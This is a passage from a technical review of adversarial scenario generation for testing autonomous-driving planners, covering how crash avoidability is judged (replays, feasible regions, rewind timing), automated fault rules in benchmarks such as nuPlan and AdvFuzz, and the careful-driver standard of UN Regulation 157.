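A crash is a planner-specific avoidable failure if the same planner, restarted two seconds before impact with different settings, finishes the run safely. An optimiser tries up to 100 combinations of settings. If none works, a separately learned cautious driver takes over from the same moment. If that driver finishes safely, the crash is a generic avoidable failure.

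The cautious driver relies on a threat function,

T(U, a) = P(failure | state U, first action a, then the baseline policy),

which is the probability of a crash if the car takes action a now and the baseline policy drives from then on. Suppose braking leads to a crash 20% of the time, accelerating 45% and holding speed 60%. The driver brakes, then compares its options again a tenth of a second later. In the experiments it samples 30 combinations of acceleration and steering at each step and takes the one with the lowest threat, which a neural network estimates.

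The baseline policy acts at random, which makes the threat function easy to learn but pessimistic. An escape that requires steering out and then straightening up looks dangerous, because a random driver would rarely straighten up afterwards. The cautious driver may therefore miss escapes that a skilled driver would find.

### How many crashes were avoidable

Nishiyama and colleagues rewarded the other vehicles for following their routes without colliding, rather than for causing crashes. They then selected 50 policies that behaved as differently from one another as possible and, for comparison, 50 that behaved similarly. All four sets (one diverse and one similar for each scene) completed about 94% of their own test runs, so the diverse traffic was not simply worse at driving.

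In the right-turn scene, the tested car drives straight while an oncoming car turns right across its path (under Japanese rules, traffic keeps left). In the crossing scene, the other car comes from the side. Each row below covers 15,000 runs.

| Scene and traffic | Crashes | Avoidable by retuning | Avoidable only by the cautious driver | Avoidable by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn, less diverse | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
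| Right turn, diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing, less diverse | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing, diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Diverse traffic raised the avoidable share of crashes from 72% to 90% in the right-turn scene and from 52% to 66% in the crossing scene. It also produced seven times as many unavoidable crashes in the crossing scene, 80 of 235, which is about a third and not about a quarter as Nishiyama and colleagues describe it. One group of unavoidable crashes came from a car that left its route and drove straight at the tested car. Replaying these crashes showed that they were poor evidence against the planner, without any rule about plausible driving.

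The 377 avoidable crashes were less varied than their number suggests. Crashes in diverse traffic happened at a wider range of angles and positions, but 375 of the avoidable ones were with the oncoming or crossing car. The other two were with the car ahead, and one revealed a clear defect. The car ahead stopped mid-turn, and the tested car braked, then accelerated again and hit it because the fan had become too narrow. A wider fan would have prevented this crash but might also make the car brake for harmless traffic elsewhere.

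Retuning is generally limited because the optimiser searches for settings that prevent one particular crash, so the 75 avoidable right-turn crashes might need 75 different settings. Some settings may also work by luck, for instance by speeding the car up just enough to slip past. If each trial had an independent 3% chance of a lucky escape, 100 trials would produce at least one 95% of the time. A fairer test of a repair would apply a single new setting to all the crashes and to ordinary traffic.

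The cautious driver can steer and the tested policy cannot, so some of the crashes that only the cautious driver avoided may call for giving the policy the ability to steer instead of better settings. Some crashes in the last column may also have been avoidable, since it counts those that two imperfect searches failed to prevent.

### When the replay should start

The two-second rewind comes from research on human reaction times, but the new driver acts as soon as the replay starts. A driver who took two seconds to react would only begin to respond at the moment of the crash. The replay therefore measures what a driver can do with two full seconds to act.

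The time a car needs to stop depends on its speed. The tested car in these experiments drove at no more than 2 m/s, about walking pace, and braked at no more than 1 m/s², so it could stop from top speed in two seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 2.9 seconds. The proportions in the table may therefore be quite different at road speeds.

Whether a crash counts as avoidable can also depend on where the replay starts, as it did for the speeding car in the first section. After the 20 m cut-in, the gap closes at 10 m/s, so a tested car that never brakes crashes two seconds later. A replay from two seconds before impact starts with a 20 m gap, and one from half a second before starts with 5 m. A driver who brakes immediately at 7 m/s² needs a gap of 7.1 m, so the crash is avoidable only in the longer replay.

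Rewinding too far causes the opposite error. If the attacker cuts in 8 m ahead, the crash comes 0.8 seconds later, so a two-second replay starts 1.2 seconds before the cut-in. A driver who happens to slow down then will avoid the crash, even though nothing had gone wrong yet. The optimiser can exploit this because it selects settings by their outcome.

Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate how far each crash must be rewound before the car could have avoided it. Their program goes back from the impact in half-second steps. From each step, it works forward past the time of the crash, finding every position the car could reach on a half-metre grid and removing those off the road or inside another vehicle. The shortest rewind that leaves a safe path is the critical time. A short critical time is worse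 for the tested policy, because the car could still have escaped shortly before impact. The 630 simulated attacks produced 208 crashes, and an ideal car could have avoided more than 90% of them from about two seconds before impact.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats timing most carefully. It measures reaction time from the moment the attack becomes visible. In one scene, the car ahead must brake at more than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds before its braking counts as visible. The tested car must then keep to its original movements for another 0.6 seconds, as a driver who had not yet reacted would, and a safe path must exist from there.

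Even this can be too generous, because the computer finds the safe path using all of the attacker's future movements. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't use them: the car waits out the delay and then brakes in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenes from their main comparison and never required braking harder than 2 m/s². A planner's crash in one of these scenes is hard to excuse, but scenes with such easy escapes are a poor test of how it handles emergencies.

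### Whether the other traffic reacts

Ghodsi and colleagues keep the other vehicles on fixed paths while the program searches for an escape. This can make a crash look easier to avoid than it was, because an attacker that would have followed the tested car into the next lane stays on its old path. It can also make a crash look harder to avoid, because when the tested car brakes, a car behind it that would have slowed down hits it instead. Ghodsi and colleagues also built a version in which the traffic reacts, but it was slow and needed much more memory, since it had to store every vehicle's position for each possible path.

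Nishiyama and colleagues' replay avoids this problem because it follows one driver at a time. But its result depends on how the other vehicles' policies behave in a situation that never occurred in the original run. If those policies brake more readily than real drivers, their braking will prevent the new driver from crashing and make the original crash look avoidable.

### The largest feasible region

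A replay sorts crashes after the attackers have caused them, so training still spends time on unavoidable ones. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024; a different team from COLLIDE's) builds the check into training. It estimates the largest feasible region, the set of situations from which some driver could still keep the tested car safe, and discourages attackers from forcing the car out of it.

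The definition comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let h(s) be −1 when the tested car is more than 0.1 m from every other vehicle and 18 when it is closer. The value of a situation s is

V*(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future steps of h],

or the worst moment that the best possible driver would have to go through. If V* is zero or less, at least one driver can stay clear of everyone and s belongs to the region. If V* is positive, no driver can.

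Nobody can try every driver, so Chen and colleagues estimate V* from 300,000 recorded steps. Two simulated drivers each supplied 100,000 steps in ordinary traffic, and one supplied another 100,000 while under attack. Running only the tested policy would have revealed only the situations that policy escapes, which may be a small part of the region.

Two neural networks learn from this data. One estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and driving as well as possible afterwards. Its training target is

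(1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V(s′)},

where s′ is the next situation and γ is 0.98, so the target is close to the worse of the present and the best achievable future. The other network estimates V(s), which should equal the lowest Q among the available actions. The data don't contain every action, so training pulls V towards the lower values: an error counts nine times as much when V is above Q as when it is below.

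Suppose that half the recorded drivers in some situation braked and escaped, with Q at −1, and the other half held their speed and crashed, with Q at 18. The correct value is −1, because braking was possible. An ordinary average would give 8.5, and the uneven weighting gives 0.9. Because 0.9 is still positive, the learned region would wrongly leave out a situation from which the car can escape. With these values of Q, more than two-thirds of the recorded drivers would have to escape for the estimate to be negative.

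Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region is sensitive to the distance threshold and to the value of h in a near-collision, which they attribute to the limited data. Following earlier work, they chose settings that brought the network's average output close to zero, then inspected maps of the region. The maps looked sensible, with the unsafe area growing with the car's speed, but there was no known correct boundary to compare them with.

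### How FREA restrains its attackers

FREA's attackers earn their reward by reaching a point on the tested car's route, and they get no extra reward for hitting it. While the tested car is in the region before and after a step, the attackers learn from this reward with PPO in the usual way. If the car is outside at either moment, the reward no longer counts, and the attackers learn only to make the situation safer. (The formula as printed needs a minus sign to do this, because V rises as danger grows.)

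FREA does not let an attacker make up for keeping the tested car outside the region by reaching its target. A comparison version that used a penalty did allow this. Attackers lost up to 1 point for each step the car spent outside the region but gained 15 for reaching their target, so an attacker could keep the car outside for 14 steps and still have a net gain.

The table shows results at junctions on two simulated maps, with a driver called Expert controlling the tested car. For runs that ended in a crash, the last two columns give the distance between the cars when the learned region first indicated that no escape was left.

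| Attackers' training | Collision rate, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 | Distance, Town05 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feasibility limit | 37.5% | 30.0% | 10.57 m | 12.40 m |
| Penalty | 11.25% | 24.29% | 9.13 m | 9.16 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.71% | 6.25 m | 4.94 m |

FREA's attackers left the car an escape for longer, at least as measured by the region they had trained with. They also caused fewer collisions, a result that doesn't depend on that region but is ambiguous. The limit should remove only unavoidable crashes, but it may have removed avoidable ones too. Chen and colleagues did not replay the crashes that the limit removed, so we don't know how many of each there were.

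FREA's training rule may cause it to miss some useful crashes. In every crash, the tested car leaves the feasible region at some point, sometimes through its own driving, for example by accelerating towards a slower vehicle. The rule depends only on whether the car is outside the region, so it discourages the attacker even when the car drove itself out. Attackers may therefore learn to avoid situations in which the tested policy makes its own mistakes. The remedy would be to restrain the attacker only when its move had left the car no safe response.

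The attacks that remain can still distinguish a better driver from a worse one. In Town05, a second driver called PlanT crashed in 10% of runs against attackers that had trained with Expert, while Expert crashed in 4%. In ordinary traffic, the rates were 1% and 0%. In Town02, the two drivers' crash rates were almost the same, at 10% and 9%.

FREA also produced many near misses, which Chen and colleagues present as useful tests. Nishiyama and colleagues are more cautious about near misses. In many of theirs, the tested car was already giving way to a driver who turned without slowing down, so a close pass alone did not indicate a defect.

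### SaFeR: choosing among likely movements

FREA's attackers sometimes cross solid lines, mount the pavement or reverse to attack again. Leaving the tested car a way to escape does not make the attacker drive like a real person. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the feasible region with a model trained on recorded traffic, which predicts a vehicle's next move much as a language model predicts the next word.

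The model chooses from 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Twice a second, SaFeR keeps only the 20 most probable combinations for the attacker. From those that leave the tested car in the feasible region, it selects the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. If all 20 would take the car outside that region, it selects the one with the lowest V. The attacker needs no trial-and-error training because SaFeR selects its movements during the run.

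Cui and colleagues used 1,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's data to measure how often the attacker hit a car that simply replayed its recorded path, and how often a working planner, Diffusion Planner, got through safely. A useful scene should threaten a car that fails to react and leave an escape for one that does. Cui and colleagues do not report how many scenes did both, but the two rates set limits on the number, provided they cover the same scenes. If the attacker hit the replaying car in 76.1% of scenes and the planner got through 86.5% safely, then both happened in at least 62.6%.

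| Method | Hits replaying car | Planner gets through | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 62.6% | 76.1% |
| SaFeR without the region | 82.7% | 52.7% | 35.4% | 52.7% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% | 25.5% | 53.6% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 16.5% | 54.9% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 51.0% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 32.4% |

SaFeR's minimum is higher than every other method's maximum, so its lead on these scenes does not depend on the missing figure. Much of the lead comes from the region. Adding it lowered the rate of collisions with the replaying car by 6.6 percentage points but raised the planner's survival rate by 33.8 points. On a second set of 1,000 scenes, from the nuPlan data, the lead is less certain because SaFeR's minimum of 55.8% is below the maximums for SAFE-SIM (61.5%) and FREA (59.0%).

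The number of candidate movements matters just as much. With only the ten most probable movements, the attacker hit the replaying car in 20.3% of scenes and the planner got through 90.1%. Most of those scenes were easy because nothing dangerous happened, so a high survival rate is informative only alongside evidence that the attack was dangerous. With 50 candidates, collisions rose only to 79.4%, and the attackers' speeds departed about three times as far from the recorded traffic as with 20.

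Diffusion Planner also supplied a third of the data from which SaFeR learned the region, so the region may partly describe the situations that this planner can handle. That would inflate the 86.5%. A planner that supplied none of the training data would be a better test.

### Escapes that exist only on paper

SaFeR's version of h depends only on the distance between the tested car and one attacker, so swerving off the road or into a third vehicle would count as an escape if the car stayed clear of the attacker. Training on recorded drivers limits this problem, since they rarely do such things, but the definition still allows them. *RiskStage* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the car must stay on the road, avoid the surrounding traffic and begin its escape after the attacker sets off.

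FREA's h covers every nearby vehicle, but during training FREA applies it to each attacker separately, using a description of that attacker and the tested car. One attacker could leave the car room to change lanes, while a second, in the next lane, could leave it room to brake. Each would pass the check, but together they could trap the car, as the slow-moving sieges in STARS could.

The region also depends on what the attackers do next. V* is calculated for the best possible driving by the tested car, but with the other vehicles behaving as they did in the data. An attacker trained afterwards may behave differently and block an escape that the network's estimate relies on. Assuming the worst possible behaviour from every other vehicle would solve this, but hardly any ordinary traffic would then count as safe, since a car in the next lane can always swerve.

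### Physically avoidable, or avoidable by a good driver

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that FREA's region depends on the controller driving the car. The objection is fair for the learned region, which is based only on the drivers in its data, but not for the region as defined, because V* covers all possible drivers. They replace the learned region with a formula based on RSS. They remove the reaction time, let both vehicles brake as hard as they physically can, and count in the car's favor how far it could move sideways before impact. The attackers then look for situations that a car could survive according to this formula but the tested policy does not.

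Removing the reaction time changes the verdict on the 8 m cut-in, the original example of a useless crash:

| Driver who sets the standard | Gap needed | Crash after an 8 m cut-in | Crash after a 15 m cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes instantly | 7.1 m | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Reacts in 0.5 s | 12.1 m | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
| Reacts in 1 s | 17.1 m | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |

"Physically avoidable" is a stricter standard for the tested car than "a good driver would have avoided it", but only when both are judged from the same moment. The physical standard assumes instant reactions, full braking and a perfectly judged swerve, so it counts more crashes against the car. A good driver needs time to notice the danger and decide what to do. But a good driver may also slow down before the cut-in, on seeing a car drift towards the lane line, and so might avoid a crash that was physically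 unavoidable once the cut-in began.

Comparing real driving programs avoids having to choose a formula for avoidability, but it gives only a minimum for the share of crashes that could have been avoided. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenes with CARLA's Autopilot driving the tested car, then ran other drivers through them. Autopilot crashed in 11% and a driver trained with PPO in 88%, so in at least 77% of the scenes the PPO driver crashed and Autopilot did not. For KING, an earlier attack method, the same calculation gives at least 87%. ScenePilot's physical limit therefore can't be credited with making these crashes avoidable. Much of the difference between the two drivers may come from the PPO driver's limited input, which was only four numbers about its surroundings, including a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle in front.

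The right standard depends on what the tester wants to know. An engineer looking for room to improve can reasonably require a computer to react faster than a person. A regulator asking whether the car drives at least as well as a careful and competent human needs a replay with a reference driver, as in Xiao and colleagues' method.

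## Quick fault rules used in large searches and benchmarks

Ghazal and colleagues' main experiments with Teach-to-Crash produced 8,163 crashes. Replaying each one with up to 100 different driver settings, as Nishiyama and colleagues did, would take up to 816,300 more simulations. Large searches and public benchmarks therefore need a fault rule that a program can apply instantly, often using little more than the cars' positions and speeds at impact. These rules are quick to apply because they ignore most of what happened before the crash, which is also why they sometimes assign fault wrongly.

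### The nuPlan rule

nuPlan is a public benchmark for planners (the part of the software that chooses the car's path), built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, adapt its fault rule for their own test suite, BehaviorBench. The suite puts a planner into 2,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, half of them chosen for heavy interaction and half at random, with several kinds of simulated traffic. Some of the simulated drivers are aggressive, but none of them trains to make the planner crash.

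The rule works through these checks:

1. If the tested car was moving at less than 0.1 m/s, it is not at fault.
2. If the other vehicle was moving at less than 0.1 m/s, the tested car is at fault.
3. If the other vehicle was within a 60° cone in front of the tested car and the gap was closing at more than 0.5 m/s, the tested car is at fault.
4. In all other cases, including contact from the side or from behind, the tested car is at fault only if it was changing lanes. It must have overlapped at least two lanes and drifted more than 0.3 m sideways.

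Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against the tested car. Taken literally, this rule covers a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, which is the useless crash that adaptive stress testing kept finding. The same crash could happen in BehaviorBench, because its pedestrians replay their recorded movements and cannot stop for a car that wasn't in the recording.

Replayed traffic is also a good reason to excuse most contact from behind. If the tested car drives more slowly than the car in the original recording, a replayed vehicle behind will run into it.

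The table applies the rule to some example crashes.

| Crash | Is the tested car at fault? | Could it have avoided the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker cuts in 8 m ahead; tested car brakes after 0.5 s and hits it | Yes | Not by braking |
| Attacker cuts in 20 m ahead; tested car never brakes | Yes | Yes |
| Oncoming car swerves into the tested car's lane; tested car has braked to walking pace | Yes | Perhaps not |
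| Car in the next lane drifts across for 3 s and touches the tested car's side | No | Yes, by braking gently |
| Tested car brakes hard for no reason; car behind hits it | No | Yes |

In the 8 m cut-in, the tested car brakes fully but still hits the attacker at a relative speed of about 7.6 m/s. The rule assigns fault to the tested car because the attacker is ahead and the gap is closing. It also assigns fault to the tested car in the 20 m cut-in, where the car did fail to brake.

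In the sideways crash, the rule makes the opposite error. Suppose both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide and travel at the same speed. The other car's centre is 2 m ahead of the tested car's, and it drifts across a 1.5 m gap at 0.5 m/s. The tested car has three seconds to fall back 2.5 m, which would let the other car pass in front of it. If it reacts after half a second, it only needs to brake at 0.8 m/s², hardly more than lifting off the accelerator. But at impact the other car is about 42° to the side, outside the cone, and the tested car has stayed in its lane, so the rule counts it as not at fault even though it did nothing during the three seconds the other car was drifting towards it.

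### What the verdict changes

In nuPlan's own scoring, a crash with another vehicle reduces the planner's score for that scene to zero if the planner is at fault. BehaviorBench calculates its score as

(1 − at-fault crash) × (1 − left the road) × (reached the goal) × (driving quality),

where the first three terms can only be 0 or 1. Since any collision ends the run, a car that crashes before its goal scores zero whoever is to blame. The fault rule therefore has almost no effect on BehaviorBench's overall score, and matters mainly for the at-fault crash rate that Distelzweig and colleagues report separately.

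They use that rate to test planners trained by self-play, in which one policy drives every car and so learns only from traffic that behaves like itself. One such planner was at fault in almost no crashes when it drove among copies of itself. Its rate was about ten times higher against cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and did not improve steadily over 100 billion training steps. The rate was highest against replayed traffic. The fault rule may explain some of that result, because a replayed car cannot give way and the tested car is counted at fault whenever the two collide front-on.

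### Small changes to the rule

*V-Max* (2025) uses a slightly different version, in which a moving car that occupies more than one lane is at fault even if it isn't drifting sideways. If the tested car straddles a lane line on a narrow road without drifting and a neighbouring car swerves into its side, the tested car is at fault under V-Max but not under BehaviorBench. Distelzweig and colleagues added BehaviorBench's drift condition to avoid false blame on narrow or curved roads.

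*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses an even shorter rule from the NAVSIM benchmark. A car is at fault if the other vehicle is in front of it and its velocity points towards that vehicle. Under this rule, a car that changes lanes into a vehicle directly beside it would not be at fault. Almost all the crashes that STARS caused with D3QN on the highway were lane-change collisions, so a tester using this rule could miss much of that policy's main weakness.

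### AdvFuzz: a search with a fault filter

*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) applies a quick fault rule to the results of a search designed to cause crashes. It cites an earlier search that found 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all caused by the other vehicles. It tests Apollo 8.0, Baidu's full driving system, with simulated cameras, radar and laser scanner, so failures can come from perception as well as from driving decisions.

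AdvFuzz's attackers follow a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that chooses a manoeuvre according to where the tested car is:

- If the tested car is behind in the same lane, the attacker slows down.
- If it is alongside in the next lane, the attacker changes into that lane.
- If it is further back in the next lane, the attacker either changes lanes or carries on, at random.
- If it is further ahead in the next lane, the attacker speeds up to overtake it.

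For a lane change, the program draws a smooth curve and rejects sharp turns. It then predicts where the tested car will be if it holds its speed, and plans the attacker's speed so that the two are likely to meet. The attackers therefore need no training to respond to the tested car, but they are much more aggressive than those in STARS.

A genetic algorithm chooses the starting positions, the tested car's destination, the weather and the time of day. It runs a batch of set-ups, keeps the most promising ones, and changes or combines them to make the next batch. A set-up is promising if the tested car ends far from its destination or comes close to another vehicle or a line it must not cross. This choice does not depend on fault. After five batches without improvement, the search starts again from random set-ups.

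The filter comes last and follows the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law for American states. It assigns fault to the attacker if the attacker hit the tested car from behind in the same lane, or if the attacker was still changing lanes and the tested car had not crossed a lane line in the previous three seconds. All other collisions count against the tested car. So does any run in which the tested car crosses a forbidden line or fails to reach its destination, even if an attacker forced it to.

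The filter's verdict on a cut-in therefore depends on whether the attacker has finished its lane change before the crash. If the attacker finishes 8 m ahead and the tested car hits it, the filter assigns fault to the tested car, even though braking could not have prevented the crash. If the attacker starts to cut in 20 m ahead and is still crossing the line when the tested car hits it two seconds later, the filter assigns fault to the attacker, even though the tested car never braked. The nuPlan rule would probably assign fault to the tested car in both cases.

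### What AdvFuzz found

Lu and colleagues ran AdvFuzz for 12 hours on a two-lane city road and compared it with random traffic and three earlier search methods. They also ran it on a four-lane highway. The figures are averages of three such runs, and "violations" include collisions and broken rules.

| Method and road | Runs | Violations | Tested car at fault | Share at fault | Types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
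| Random, two-lane | 900 | 92 | 5 | 5.43% | 2 |
| NSGAII-DT, two-lane | 922 | 211 | 13 | 6.16% | 2 |
| AV-Fuzzer, two-lane | 566 | 260 | 37 | 14.10% | 5 |
| AutoFuzz, two-lane | 917 | 163 | 28 | 16.92% | 6 |
| AdvFuzz, two-lane | 708 | 540 | 470 | 87.04% | 10 |
| AdvFuzz, highway | 681 | 340 | 233 | 68.53% | 14 |

On the two-lane road, AdvFuzz found a violation that was the tested car's fault every 1.53 minutes on average. AV-Fuzzer, the next fastest, took 19.64 minutes. The headline claim is that AdvFuzz's share of violations that were the car's fault is more than seven times that of other methods, but this compares it with the average of the four other methods. AdvFuzz's share is about five times that of AutoFuzz, the best of them.

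The methods also differed in how fault was assigned. AdvFuzz's own filter assigned fault for its collisions, while two of the authors did so by hand for the other four methods. Two authors reviewed 268 of AdvFuzz's violations and found that the filter was right in 91.79% of them. It was right in 90.91% of the cases where it assigned fault to the tested car and 76.09% of those where it assigned fault to an attacker.

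These three percentages are exactly consistent with a sample containing 101 broken-rule runs, which the filter automatically counts as the tested car's fault. The other 167 runs would then be collisions, and the filter would have judged 145 of them (87%) correctly. It would have blamed the tested car for 121 collisions, and the reviewers would have agreed on 110 of those.

If the two-lane results had the same mix, about 230 of the 470 violations would be collisions that people would also blame on Apollo. That is still about six times AV-Fuzzer's 37, so AdvFuzz would still lead after correcting for the filter's mistakes.

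Doubling the length of the zones around each attacker from 20 m to 40 m gives the tested car more room to react and greatly reduces the number of violations that are its fault. On the two-lane road, at-fault violations fell from 470 to 129, while their share of all violations rose slightly, from 87.04% to 90.21%. On the highway, they fell from 233 to 100, and their share rose from 68.53% to 78.13%. As with the limits in STARS, gentler attackers produce fewer failures but cleaner evidence of fault.

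Lu and colleagues sorted the violations into types by hand, considering both how the vehicles moved and why Apollo failed. These types are more useful to an engineer than a label such as "rear-end collision", but they overlap. In two of them, attackers collide with each other and Apollo then hits the wreck because it perceives the two vehicles as one. A single repair to perception might fix both. In two others, Apollo gets stuck because it cannot plan a path. Some violations may not be driving faults, since Apollo's software can slow down after hours of continuous simulation. Lu and colleagues restarted its modules regularly to limit this.

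### Teach-to-Crash and the methods it competes with

Teach-to-Crash has no comparable filter. Ghazal and colleagues estimate fault from the tested car's speed and the side on which the other vehicle made contact, but they don't report results by fault. They judge a crash useful if there was room to avoid it.

They compare Teach-to-Crash with two earlier methods. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to move the attackers around a grid of nine cells, with the tested car in the middle one. In the paper's own tests, 3,981 of 4,945 runs (81%) ended in a collision, compared with 25% for random movements. These figures include every collision, whoever caused it. Each cell is only as long as the tested car, so an attacker of the same length at the centre of the cell directly in front would leave no gap between the two cars.

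The other method, *ChatScene* (2024), uses a language model to describe a dangerous scene, then finds code snippets that match the description and runs them in CARLA. Unlike Teach-to-Crash, it doesn't learn from the results of earlier runs when it writes new scenes.

Each Teach-to-Crash script sets two attackers' grid positions and speeds for each of six ten-second steps. A small model (GPT-5 nano) writes the scripts, and a stronger one (GPT-5 mini) redirects it when progress stalls. Progress counts as stalled unless both the crash rate and the average time to a crash have improved since the last good result or reached their targets of 90% and 12 seconds.

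The stronger model was meant to be used rarely, but it guided 84% of the scripts. The 12-second target was probably too strict, since the average crash came after 18.31 seconds. In the faster of two set-ups, scripts written with the stronger model's guidance caused crashes 90.78% of the time, against 92.58% for those written without it. This comparison is biased against the guided scripts, because the stronger model was used when the search was going badly, but it gives no evidence that guidance raised the crash rate. Ghazal and colleagues point out that guided scripts produced over 77% of the crashes, but they also made up 78% of the scripts in that set-up.

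The tested car's target speed was 60 mph in one set-up and about 48 mph in the other. Each entry below gives the 60 mph result first.

| Method | Runs ending in a crash | Diversity score | Avoidable share of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 91.10% / 90.48% | 0.539 / 0.554 | 39.80% / 80.27% |
| PAFOT | 77.67% / 80.50% | 0.336 / 0.339 | 30.91% / 30.80% |
| ChatScene | 52.40% / 75.65% | 0.522 / 0.522 | 23.56% / 78.65% |

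Teach-to-Crash averaged a crash rate of 90.79%, a diversity score of 0.547 and an avoidable share of 60.04% across the two set-ups. PAFOT found more crashes per hour of simulated driving, 179 against 136, although its rate varied widely between searches.

### Diversity of scripts, not of crashes

The diversity score is a Jaccard distance, which depends on how many entries two scripts share. Each script has 12 entries, one for each attacker at each step, and each entry records a position and a 10 mph speed band. If two scripts share s entries, their distance is 1 − s/(24 − s). A score of 0.547 corresponds to sharing about 7.5 of the 12 entries, and PAFOT's average of about 0.34 corresponds to sharing about 9.6.

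Two scripts chosen at random would almost never share an entry and would be about 0.99 apart. Nonsense scripts can therefore easily score high, so a high score is meaningful only alongside a high crash rate. Teach-to-Crash does well on both, but the score is based on what the attackers were told to do, not on how the crashes happened.

The timing of the crashes makes this worse. A run stops at the first collision, so one that crashes after 18 seconds uses only the first two of its six steps. The other eight entries never take effect, but they still count towards the score. Two scripts with the same first two steps and completely different later ones are 1 − 4/20 = 0.8 apart, even though, all else being equal, they would lead to the same crash at 18 seconds.

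The count of about 404 "clusters" of failures per search has the same weakness. A cluster is a distinct script that caused a crash, so changing one speed from 29 to 31 mph creates a new one. Each search produced about 408 crashes, so almost every crash counted as its own cluster. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether the three methods found the same failures. They also did not compare Teach-to-Crash with a search method designed for diversity.

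### Why slower cars had more "avoidable" crashes

The avoidability test counts a crash as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds before it, the car had free space to the side or enough clear road to stop. The test requires about 57 m of clear road at 60 mph (26.8 m/s) and about 37 m at 48 mph (21.5 m/s). A crash with 45 m of clear road and no room to the side would therefore count as unavoidable at 60 mph but avoidable at 48 mph.

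The effect is strongest when the tested car runs into a stationary vehicle without braking. At 60 mph, the car is 54 m away two seconds before impact and needs 57 m to stop. At 48 mph, it is 43 m away and needs only 37 m. If there is no free space to the side, every such crash would therefore count as unavoidable at 60 mph and avoidable at 48 mph. The result changes at about 56 mph, between the two speeds that Ghazal and colleagues chose. If the check went back three seconds, these crashes would count as avoidable at both speeds.

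If the vehicle ahead is moving, the threshold matters less. Two seconds before impact, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph is 27 m ahead of a tested car at 60 mph, or 16 m ahead of one at 48 mph. Both crashes count as unavoidable under the rule because neither gap leaves room for a complete stop. But the tested car only has to slow to 30 mph, which takes about 14 m of the gap from 60 mph and 5 m from 48 mph.

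The threshold could explain much of the rise from 39.80% to 80.27%, but only if many of the crashes involved stationary or very slow vehicles, or happened with a moderate amount of clear road ahead. PAFOT's share barely changed between the two speeds, so shortening the required distance does not raise every method's result. Its attackers may stay so close to the tested car that it never has either distance available. Ghazal and colleagues could separate the effect of the threshold from that of how the crashes happened by applying the 37 m threshold to the 60 mph crashes.

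Teach-to-Crash also had an advantage on this measure because it instructed its small model to prefer avoidable crashes and gave it feedback labelling each crash as avoidable or not. ChatScene had no such feedback, but its avoidable share was within two percentage points of Teach-to-Crash's at 48 mph. At 60 mph, Teach-to-Crash's lead is larger but less certain, because its avoidable share had a standard deviation of 18 points across ten searches.

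Ghazal and colleagues say their test is no substitute for a full search for escape routes. They also tested only one map, with two attackers and ordinary lane-following, and did not measure the cost of running the language models. Replaying a random sample of crashes would be a practical way to check the quick test. Lu and colleagues reviewed 268 crashes by hand, and replaying that many of the 8,163 with 100 settings each would take at most 26,800 simulations. This would estimate the share of crashes that those replays could avoid to within about six percentage points, and show how often the quick test is wrong.

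## CARS: comparison with a careful and competent driver

The nuPlan rule assigns fault from the positions and speeds of the cars when they touch, regardless of whether a good driver would have avoided that situation. CARS, a test system that Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, replays each crash with a model of a careful and competent driver in the tested car. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts against the tested policy. The careful and competent driver standard comes from UN vehicle regulations.

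### What Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car without the driver's input. It applies only to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version published as *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) allows up to 130 km/h.

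The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex separates preventable from unpreventable collisions by simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. It adds that an automated system might prevent some crashes that this driver could not, and the main text requires the system to avoid any collision it safely can. The careful driver is therefore a minimum standard, and the automated car may still be at fault for a crash that this driver would also have had.

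For cut-ins, the regulation also gives a formula. If the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the difference in speed in m/s and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by v. The measurement starts when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane line. In the earlier example, with the tested car at 20 m/s and the attacker at 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The tested car must therefore avoid a collision after the 15 m and 20 m cut-ins, but the formula does not cover the 8 m one.

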